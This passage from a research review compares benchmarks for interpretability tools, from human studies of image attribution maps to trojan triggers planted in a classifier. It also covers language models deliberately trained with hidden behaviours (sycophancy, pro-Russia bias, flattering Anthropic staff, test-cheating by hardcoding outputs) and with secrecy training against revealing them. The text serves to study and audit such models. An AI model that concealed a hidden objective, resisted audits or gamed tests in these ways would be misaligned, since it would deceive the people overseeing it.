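| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements for the huskies and wolves, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The researchers conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak, because people who saw the map made without the model did slightly worse than the group without maps on two tasks and slightly better on the third.

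The methods with the best deletion scores were often among the least useful, and across methods the relationship between deletion score and usefulness was weak or even negative. Colin and colleagues suspect that attribution fails on the foxes because it shows where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights the ears of both species does not show which ear shape the network associates with each label. The regions highlighted for the two classes did look most alike in the fox task, but the experiment had only three tasks, which also differ in other ways, so it cannot isolate this cause.

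Attribution methods also differ in how their maps look, which makes it hard to tell whether people benefit from a more correct map or just a clearer one. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making their own heat maps. They asked 200 people to predict how an AI would sort curves into two classes, though the "AI" was only a rule. The researchers made each curve by adding a peak for class A or a valley for class B to a random wiggle. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the added one. The map showed where it was but not which class it indicated.

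The researchers shifted the highlighted area so that it overlapped the correct stretch of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one kind of map. After practicing on 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback and then described the rule in words.

| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
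| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Chance is 50%, so people shown the two least correct kinds of map learned almost nothing from them. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference, although it would clearly improve the score on a benchmark that measures overlap. The difference between 85% and 100% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Even with perfect maps, some participants scored high and others stayed near chance.

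Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy on the prediction task only when the maps were fully correct. People with misleading maps could not tell how little they had understood, which is a good reason not to replace the task with a questionnaire. The study had no group without a map, so it measures the effect of an explanation's correctness, not the effect of having an explanation. Its result fits the older finding that explanations with better automated scores are not reliably more helpful to people. Baer and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of three saliency methods by Kares and colleagues, in which the best method depended on whether ratings, human tasks or automated metrics were used.

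### Recognizing a wrong prediction

People who use a model often need to know when to reject its output. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Most groups also saw either a heat map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heat map came from a separate program that finds the most noticeable object without using the classifier.

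| Visual aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the region that best preserves the label) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did no better than the map that ignores the classifier, and the similar images did significantly better than both. On dog breeds, the similar images and extremal perturbation significantly reduced accuracy.

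A third of the images had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third had tiny alterations designed to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dog breeds. People accepted too many labels, and most of the visual aids did not prevent this.

The researchers also weighted the unaltered images by how often each kind occurs in the original data sets, where most labels are correct. This moved the group with similar images into first place for dog breeds, with 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is high enough. All the other groups did worse than this rule. A benchmark of this kind should therefore use a mix of cases that resembles the intended use, or report the results for each kind of case separately.

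Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three automated scores that are higher when a heat map falls on the labelled object. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. They also tested 11 machine learning experts, who averaged 76.7% with similar images and 68.0% with Grad-CAM. The groups had only six and five people, and the difference is about twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence about experts.

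*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Two were heat maps, and the other two came from networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored pieces of training images, called prototypes. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a second task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation but no class name, and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time. Chance is 25%, a fair baseline because the four options would look identical without the explanations.

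Comparing such different explanations required some simplification. One network uses a decision tree with 511 decision nodes, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object to such changes because benchmarks should measure complexity too. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid their activation values, so participants did not follow the networks' actual process. The full explanations could do better or worse than the simplified versions tested.

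### Judging whether a model is defective

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models worked normally and others had a deliberately introduced defect.

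One defective model had learned to rely on the background. Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the defective model anyway. In a separate check on a network that told birds from dogs by their backgrounds, the maps did highlight the background, so people can fail to act on an explanation even when it shows the fault.

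Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, and most said they did so because of its predictions. Every participant also saw attribution maps, so the evidence that the predictions led to the rejections rests on the reasons people gave. A comparison group that saw only the photographs and predictions would have shown directly whether the maps affected the ratings.

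### Planting triggers for people to find

In all of these experiments, people looked at inputs that someone else had chosen. An engineer may instead need to find a fault that no available image reveals. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark for this problem by planting faults, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong label when an image contains a trigger. The researchers chose the triggers, so they knew the right answers.

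| Type of trigger | How it appears | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted onto the photograph | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in another texture | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

There were four triggers of each type. The team planted them by training a ResNet-50 for two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered examples mixed in. For patches and styles, it changed and mislabelled one image in 3,000. For natural features, it only relabelled photographs that already contained the object, about one in 1,500 for each trigger. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

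When planting the triggers, the team took two steps to prevent the network from learning a simpler rule than the intended one. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network could not just react to a sharp border. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class of photograph. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan". For these triggers, the team also added the trigger to photographs of other classes and kept their correct labels, so the network had to learn the combination of star and wallet rather than the star alone.

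The team tested nine feature synthesis methods. Seven came from earlier work:

- TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct hidden triggers
- four variants of feature visualization, which constructs images that strongly activate a chosen unit in the network
- adversarial patches, which are small images optimized to produce a chosen wrong label
- robust feature-level adversaries, which are similar patches made with an image generator so that they look more like real objects

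The team developed the other two from the last of these methods. One retrains the image generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches, then searches a collection of natural images for pieces that activate the network similarly and also fool it.

For each trigger, each method produced 100 images, and the team kept the ten with the best optimization scores. Survey participants then looked at these images and picked the trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had its own survey, and a tenth survey combined all nine methods. A different group of 100 people took each survey, for a total of 1,000 people. Each survey had 12 questions about triggers and one attention check.

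On average, no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. SNAFUE, one variant of feature visualization, and the two methods based on robust feature-level adversaries did best. TABOR and two other variants of feature visualization showed little sign of working. No method worked for the style triggers.

With 100 people per survey, the standard error for one method on one trigger is at most 5 percentage points. Two methods therefore have to differ by up to 14 points on a trigger for the difference to be statistically significant. More participants would reduce this error but would not show how the methods perform on triggers other than these 12.

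The benchmark's main weakness is its control. The team compared the methods with the 12.5% success rate expected from random guessing instead of running a survey without visualizations. But people who guess may prefer some options, so their real success rate on a given trigger could be higher or lower than 12.5%. A better control would show another group images synthesized from the same network before the team planted the triggers. Those images would include whatever the network normally associates with the label, such as ordinary features of a bullfrog, so any improvement over this control would come from evidence of the trigger.

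Casper and colleagues note that their triggers do not cover every kind of feature that can cause a failure, and that their results may depend on the multiple-choice format. They also note that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. They say it is unclear how much failing this benchmark should count against a tool.

The participants were also untrained crowdworkers. An engineer who knows what synthesized images usually look like might learn more from them. But engineers don't get a list of eight options that includes the right answer, and they don't know in advance that a fault exists. The survey scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often an engineer would succeed, although they can still help compare methods.

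### Attribution methods on the same network

Attribution methods need an input to explain, so they cannot reveal a trigger that appears in none of the available images. Casper and colleagues tested them separately on an easier task. They pasted patch triggers onto 100 photographs and ran 16 attribution methods on these images for both the ResNet-50 and a second network with the same triggers. They scored each attribution map by its correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

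Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley sampling and two other methods did somewhat better than it on average.

The mask has the same problem as the planted shapes in earlier benchmarks, because the network may use only part of the patch. Suppose the network recognizes the smiley by its mouth, which takes up a quarter of a 64-by-64-pixel patch in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. A map that marked exactly the mouth would be correct, but its correlation with the mask would be only 0.48. The low scores show that most of the maps outlined the trigger poorly, but they do not prove that the maps misrepresent the network.

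Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution methods on the same task. This goes further than their evidence, because people judged the synthesized images while a formula scored the attribution maps, and a correlation of 0.3 can't be compared with a survey result of 30%.

The two kinds of method also have different uses. Attribution is useful when someone has a photograph that the network gets wrong and wants to know which part caused the error. Developers did not design it to find unseen faults. Even when someone has such a photograph, looking at it may be enough. If the network labels a dinner table "cicada", an engineer can cover the fork and run the network again to see whether the label changes.

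### The follow-up competition

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report how outside teams did on the same network. One challenge was to beat the previous best survey result of 49%. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved version of the method that retrains an image generator. The original study and the competition found several methods that helped people identify every patch and natural-feature trigger, but the style triggers remained unsolved.

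In the other challenge, teams had to guess four natural-feature triggers that the organizers had kept secret. They could use any method and had no list of options to choose from.

| Team | Spoon gives "lawn mower" | Carrot gives "drum" | Chair gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant gives "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
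| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Two teams found all four. Their success is much stronger evidence than a multiple-choice result, since hardly anyone would guess that a carrot makes a network predict "drum". It also shows what these tools can do for specialists who know them well.

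For some of the wrong guesses, the tool had probably found normal features of the label instead of the trigger, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag. Both teams that found all four triggers compared the planted network with a clean one. Nicolson, for example, ranked words by how much more strongly they affected the planted network's label than the clean network's. Having a clean network may not be the only reason they succeeded, but it is an advantage that an engineer checking a newly trained model will often lack.

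### Replacing people with a model

Surveys take time and money, so Casper and colleagues also gave their multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. People did better and were more consistent. However, people were scored by the share who chose the right option, and CLIP by its average confidence in that option. A model that always slightly preferred the right option could therefore score barely above chance (12.5%) despite being correct every time. CLIP also dates from 2021, so its failure is weak evidence about how well current models could judge explanations.

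In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate human judgments of explanations. Their 24 annotators gave 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers, answering questions such as whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves. On that question, the model's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 for an individual annotator. The annotator's own rating probably helped determine the most common one, which inflates the human figure somewhat.

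A model that imitated these ratings perfectly would still measure only plausibility. This caused problems when Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted the RISE method to maximize only their model's score. The resulting maps highlighted regions with no clear basis and left out others. Predicting ratings makes it easier to find out which explanations people like, but it does not change the results on prediction and fault-finding.

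Language models can take the prediction test instead of rating explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. The explanations usually helped a little, but the language models did surprisingly well without them. Given only the task and the class names, and none of the classifier's outputs, they still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several data sets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a language model must also predict the classifier's wrong label for at least 40% of its mistakes.

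Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solve the classification task themselves and make little use of the explanations. In one example, one method's explanation listed words about teeth and dentistry as evidence for the label "dentist", while another method's listed words about professors and scholarship as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on that group of labels. Explanations made a clearer difference for classes that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

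Hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", does not fix the problem, because an explanation can still score well without containing any information about how the classifier works. The team tested this fix by adding a trivial comparator that explains each prediction by naming the original class. It beat every real method, because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and the language model could then classify the texts on its own.

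The language models in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so they were far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also solve the task better without one. Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks, more cases that the classifier gets wrong, several language models as judges, and a comparison condition that reveals the labels.

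Another approach is to train a new stand-in for each explanation method, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). The stand-in also receives explanations during the test. The paper treats this as safe because the explanations consist only of parts of the input and so add no information. But the choice of which parts to highlight can reveal the label, as the example of the full stop and the comma shows.

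Testing explanations on people may also cost less than benchmark builders expect. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one attribution method on one task costs about $50. At that price, builders can use a model to screen many configurations and then test the best ones on people. They should also test a few of the rejected configurations on people, to check whether the screening discards explanations that help them.

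## Testing tools on language models with planted behaviours

Researchers also plant faults in language models, and they usually let an AI system do the searching instead of human participants. They call a language model with a deliberately trained behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Train an existing language model until it reliably shows a chosen behaviour, such as flattering every user.
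2. Give an AI investigator, which is another language model, the output of one tool applied to the trained model.
3. Have the investigator describe the hidden behaviour, or predict what the model will do on new inputs.
4. Score its answers against the planted behaviour, and compare the score with that of an investigator without the tool.

An AI investigator can repeat the search for a planted behaviour hundreds of times. Human teams have done similar searches, and in one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out in *AuditBench* (2026) that people cannot repeat a search once they know the answer.

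### When asking the model is enough

A white-box tool can seem to help even when the model would have revealed its behaviour in conversation. Suppose an investigator without tools finds a behaviour in 40% of attempts, and one with a sparse autoencoder finds it in 60%. If the first investigator could also have reached 60% by asking the model to explain its answers, the improvement did not require access to the model's activations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

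Models with planted behaviours often reveal them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing a behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Their attempts to elicit an admission of the behaviour succeeded on about 51% of test prompts for the models trained on documents and about 9% for those trained on conversations. Further training against such admissions cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. Zhong and colleagues instead controlled each model's statements about itself, which lets them measure how much asking the model helps.

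### Pando's hidden rules

Each Pando model answers a yes-or-no question about a case described by ten fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to recommend buying a car, given fields such as its brand, year and price. In another, it decides whether to recommend a film, and in the third, whether a request violates a policy. A randomly generated decision tree determines the correct answers. The simplest trees test one field, for example by approving every car from 2010 or earlier. The deepest trees test four fields, with different thresholds on different branches.

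The team trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples each. It kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation cases. The prompt never states the rule, so an investigator cannot simply read it there. The models also differ in how they explain themselves:

- Some learned to follow each answer with the true reason.
- Some learned to give only the answer.
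- Some learned to follow each correct answer with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

With 20 models for each combination of scenario, tree depth and kind of explanation, there are 720 models in total.

Every method uses the model's answers to the same ten random cases, and most also use the output of one tool run on those cases. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from this, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the other 90 cases. The score is the share of those 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's prediction matches the model's answer. One method asks the model for a reason by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

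### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten labelled examples, $V$ the explanation the model gives when asked, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor $A_0$ if it has the examples, the explanation and the new case, and $A_1$ if it also has the tool's output. The gain from the tool is never negative, and it has an upper limit:

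$$A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The quantity $I$ is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer, beyond what is in the examples, the explanation and the new case. If the output adds none, $I$ is zero and the tool cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

In the proof, the best predictor picks the likelier answer given the information available. A tool's output can change the probability of "yes", and the gain in accuracy is at most the average size of this change. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that average in terms of $I$.

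The bound allows large gains from little information. A gain of 5 percentage points requires $I$ to be at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$, while the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 on the same scale. The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real investigator can overlook a pattern in the ten examples, so a tool might help by pointing out something the examples already show.

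### What helped on Pando

The next table shows average accuracy on the 90 new cases. Each column covers 240 models. RelP (relevance patching) is a form of gradient attribution that changes the backward calculation through the network.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Misleading explanation | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| The model's own reason | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
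| Gradient | 77.9% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 75.5% | 72.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 75.5% | 70.7% |
| Nothing, but a decision-tree search replaces the language models | 77.1% | 78.5% | 76.3% |

When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points on either side of each average, so the plain gradient's lead is less certain than RelP's.

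The last column illustrates the elicitation confounder. RelP added 6.4 points on models with faithful explanations, more than in either of the other columns, but asking the model a simple question worked even better. A benchmark that used only such models and didn't test asking would have shown RelP's largest gain and missed the better method.

The decision-tree search, which used the same ten examples and no tool, beat the language models by 2 to 3.5 points. With misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The search had the advantage of correctly assuming that the hidden rule was a tree, but its result shows that GPT-5.1 did not extract all the information in the examples. Higher accuracy in the other columns is therefore not enough to show that a tool supplied new information.

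Checking which fields the inferred rules mention gives better evidence. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which is high only if a rule names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. On models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4, the tree search 68.0 and the examples alone 61.6. On the deepest trees, RelP led the examples alone by 22.7 points in F1 but only 3.6 points in accuracy. RelP helped the investigator find the right fields, but the investigator still had trouble working out the thresholds.

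The number of examples also affects the comparison. On models without faithful explanations, RelP's lead in accuracy was about 10 points with three examples instead of ten, and it shrank as examples were added.

### Why most of the tools did not help

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues turned several tools' outputs into an importance score for each of the five car fields that take only two values. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field it was, how much from its value, and how much from whether the hidden rule used it, which is the only source that helps an investigator find the rule.

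The field's role in the rule explained 56% of the variation on top of the other two sources for RelP, 19% for the plain gradient, and only 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47%, so some fields got high scores and others low scores largely regardless of the rule. The researchers conclude that the logit lens mostly shows how the model represents the task, while gradients show what affects the decision.

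This explanation fits the logit lens well but does not cover every failure. In the version of the sparse autoencoder used in the main comparison, field identity and the rule each explained less than 1% of the variation. The analysis also leaves out circuit tracing. For sparse autoencoders, the team had to build each field's score from the features whose descriptions mention the field, which could lose useful information.

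Pando's design also suits gradients. Each field corresponds to particular words in the prompt, so adding up the gradients over those words gives a score for the field. A model that responds to sarcasm, by contrast, might not depend on any particular words. The researchers consider the negative results more informative, because tools that fail on rules as simple as Pando's are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

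They also had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try to improve the investigator. The agent ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, but raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over RelP and found no new source of information. This makes it less likely that poor prompts caused the failures, though one automated search is limited evidence.

### AuditBench and free investigation

AuditBench lets the investigator choose its own questions, whereas Pando's investigators have to work with ten cases that someone else picked. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Pando's, with 14 planted behaviours. These include agreeing with users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

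Each behaviour comes in four versions, because the team planted it with either documents or conversations and then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. The milder method shows the model only replies that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger one, KTO, also uses replies that do reveal it as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the investigator lists ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any guess matches. The team compared chat alone with chat plus each of 12 tools, and ran every configuration 16 times on each model.

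| Available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format. The second has it write what a user might say next, and the third fixes the first words of the model's reply. They helped only when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, so part of the gain probably comes from trying a wider range of prompts.

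Results for white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the models. The five tools were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles. Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it generates text, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On conversation-trained models it hardly changed, and on models with KTO training it fell by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

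Black-box methods matched some of the white-box successes. One planted behaviour was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. On a document-trained model with the milder secrecy training, chat alone found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. But text completion and fixed reply openings, both with the helper, each found it in 15. Comparing sparse autoencoders only with chat would have overstated the need for access to the activations.

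### Good evidence, poor investigations

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran it on a fixed set of inputs and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

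Investigators often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without the helper, they never used it. Others used tools badly, for example by starting the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

Some tools also distracted the investigators. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and investigators followed these false leads. Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations with a model, also distracted them. Investigators that read the summaries sent about a third as many prompts of their own as investigators with chat alone. Half of those that read the summaries used their prompts to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that had little to do with the planted behaviours.

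The third reason is that recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out an unknown one. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue. But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

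A benchmark therefore needs both measurements. The judge in the first test knows the answer, so it can spot clues that others would miss. The second test depends on the investigator as well as the tool, and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger investigator might close some of the gap, so builders should rerun old tools when they change the investigator.

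AuditBench's success rate also does not account for false alarms. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success, but someone auditing a real model would have to check all ten. Benchmark builders could measure false alarms by including models with no planted behaviour and asking the investigator to rate its confidence in each guess.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Training can leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find. AuditBench's investigator asked the model that praised Anthropic researchers to write user messages, and many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder secrecy training. The method worked because the model reproduced its training data, and a behaviour that develops naturally may not leave such an obvious trace.

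*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. Its system runs a model on many real prompts, flags unexpected replies and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a short program contained a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

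An AI predictor is given a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if the change was at most 15. The team left out edits with effects in between.

Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language all failed to improve on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, again without improvement.

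They suggest that planted behaviours are easier because they look out of place in the activations. For example, if someone trains a model to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. With the misread program, the cause was in the prompt. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the tool that describes activations in words, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

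Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour, so the comparison with planted behaviours is not exact. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edit. All three tools use activations, so the result does not cover gradient attribution, which did best on Pando.

### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) kept the planted behaviour the same and varied how models were trained to have it. It used three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Most of the models were versions of OLMo2-1B, a small language model with public training data.

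A behaviour that a model shows more often may be easier to detect, whatever the training method. The team therefore measured the share of relevant prompts on which each model showed its behaviour, then adjusted the training to make these rates similar. For each behaviour, all versions had rates within 6 percentage points of a reference version, except the cake models trained on documents, which had slightly lower rates.

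Six of the seven training methods start from a finished model and train it on conversations, documents, or pairs of better and worse replies, with or without unrelated data mixed in. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimization (DPO). The seventh method changes some of the data in OLMo's own DPO stage, so the model picks up the behaviour during its normal training, which is closer to how a behaviour might arise in practice.

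Tool success still varied widely among models that showed a behaviour about equally often. The more realistic method usually gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. The logit lens followed this pattern less consistently, and did not follow it on the Italian food models.

Behaviours were even harder to find after distillation, in which the team trained a fresh model on the outputs of a model with a planted behaviour. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on the original models, but only 16.3% on the distilled ones. The team suggests that unnatural training text leaves a recognizable style in the original models. Distilled models may not pick up that style, because they learn from another model's ordinary replies.

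Other choices had less predictable effects. Changing the base model or the way the submarine data was generated sometimes changed which training method was easiest to read. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, which some researchers recommend to make planted behaviours less obvious, made activation oracles clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons and clearly more accurate in two others. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but the team tested this only on the cake models.

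The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with the planted behaviour to the original model. The winning teams in the image competition also had a clean network for comparison. People auditing a new model often don't have an original to compare it with.

These were small models with harmless behaviours, so the exact success rates may not apply to larger ones. The reason to trust the seventh method is that it resembles normal training. The lower scores found in the experiment don't add to that reason, because a behaviour that is harder to find is not necessarily more realistic.

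### Damage from the planting

Training a model to have a planted behaviour can also make it worse at other tasks. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared planted models with the originals on general knowledge, chat quality, and how natural their reasoning and activations were. To test the reasoning, they had a language model guess whether a solution to a maths problem came from the planted model or the original. If the planted model's reasoning were natural, the guesser would be right only 50% of the time, the same as chance.

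They examined 80 of Pando's car models, all from the group without explanations. On average, chat quality was 85.7% of the original model's, and the guesser identified the source of the reasoning about 77% of the time. They then retrained each model with DPO to follow the same rule at least 95% of the time. Chat quality rose to about 94% of the original model's and the guesser's accuracy fell to about 55%, so much of the damage was avoidable.

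This matters for Pando's test of asking models for their reasons. One of the released models gave no reason when asked, because it had learned to reply with a single word. This failure is different from an intact model hiding its reasons, and it could make asking look less useful than it would be with an intact one.

Wang and colleagues then repeated Pando's procedure on the old and new versions. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality improved, the more the logit lens tended to help the investigator recover its rule. They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, where the success of the logit lens had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

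The evidence that damage causes the logit lens to fail is still weak. Nineteen models is a small sample, and differences between the three behaviours could account for part of the correlation. Scores for individual models are also noisy. When the team ran the RelP investigator five times on the same Pando model, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. The correlation also does not show how much the logit lens improved on average, so it does not overturn Pando's result.

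Wang and colleagues trained 163 medical models to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their answers, then examined them with the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy tended to show more signs of the bias in the lens's output (a correlation of 0.49). But among models with the gender bias, those with better chat quality tended to show fewer signs (−0.40).

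In models with the racial bias, the written reasoning mentioned race in 79% of the biased answers. The figure was 44% for gender and 9% for age. Black-box investigators were also most successful with race and least successful with age.

Other researchers have also found damaged models. According to Wang and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many released models had become worse at following instructions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models with planted behaviours often contradict themselves when asked the same question repeatedly, while the leading companies' models rarely do.

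### What the two findings mean for builders

Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made behaviours harder to find, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original were often easier to read. These findings about training methods do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups mean different things by "realistic" and their clearest results come from different tools.

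| | Szablewski and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model realistic | It learned the behaviour much as it would in normal training | It kept the original's abilities and style |
| Main finding | Activation oracles and steering often did worse on realistic models | The logit lens often did better on realistic models |
| Likely error in a careless benchmark | Training traces make tools look too good | Damage makes some tools look too weak |
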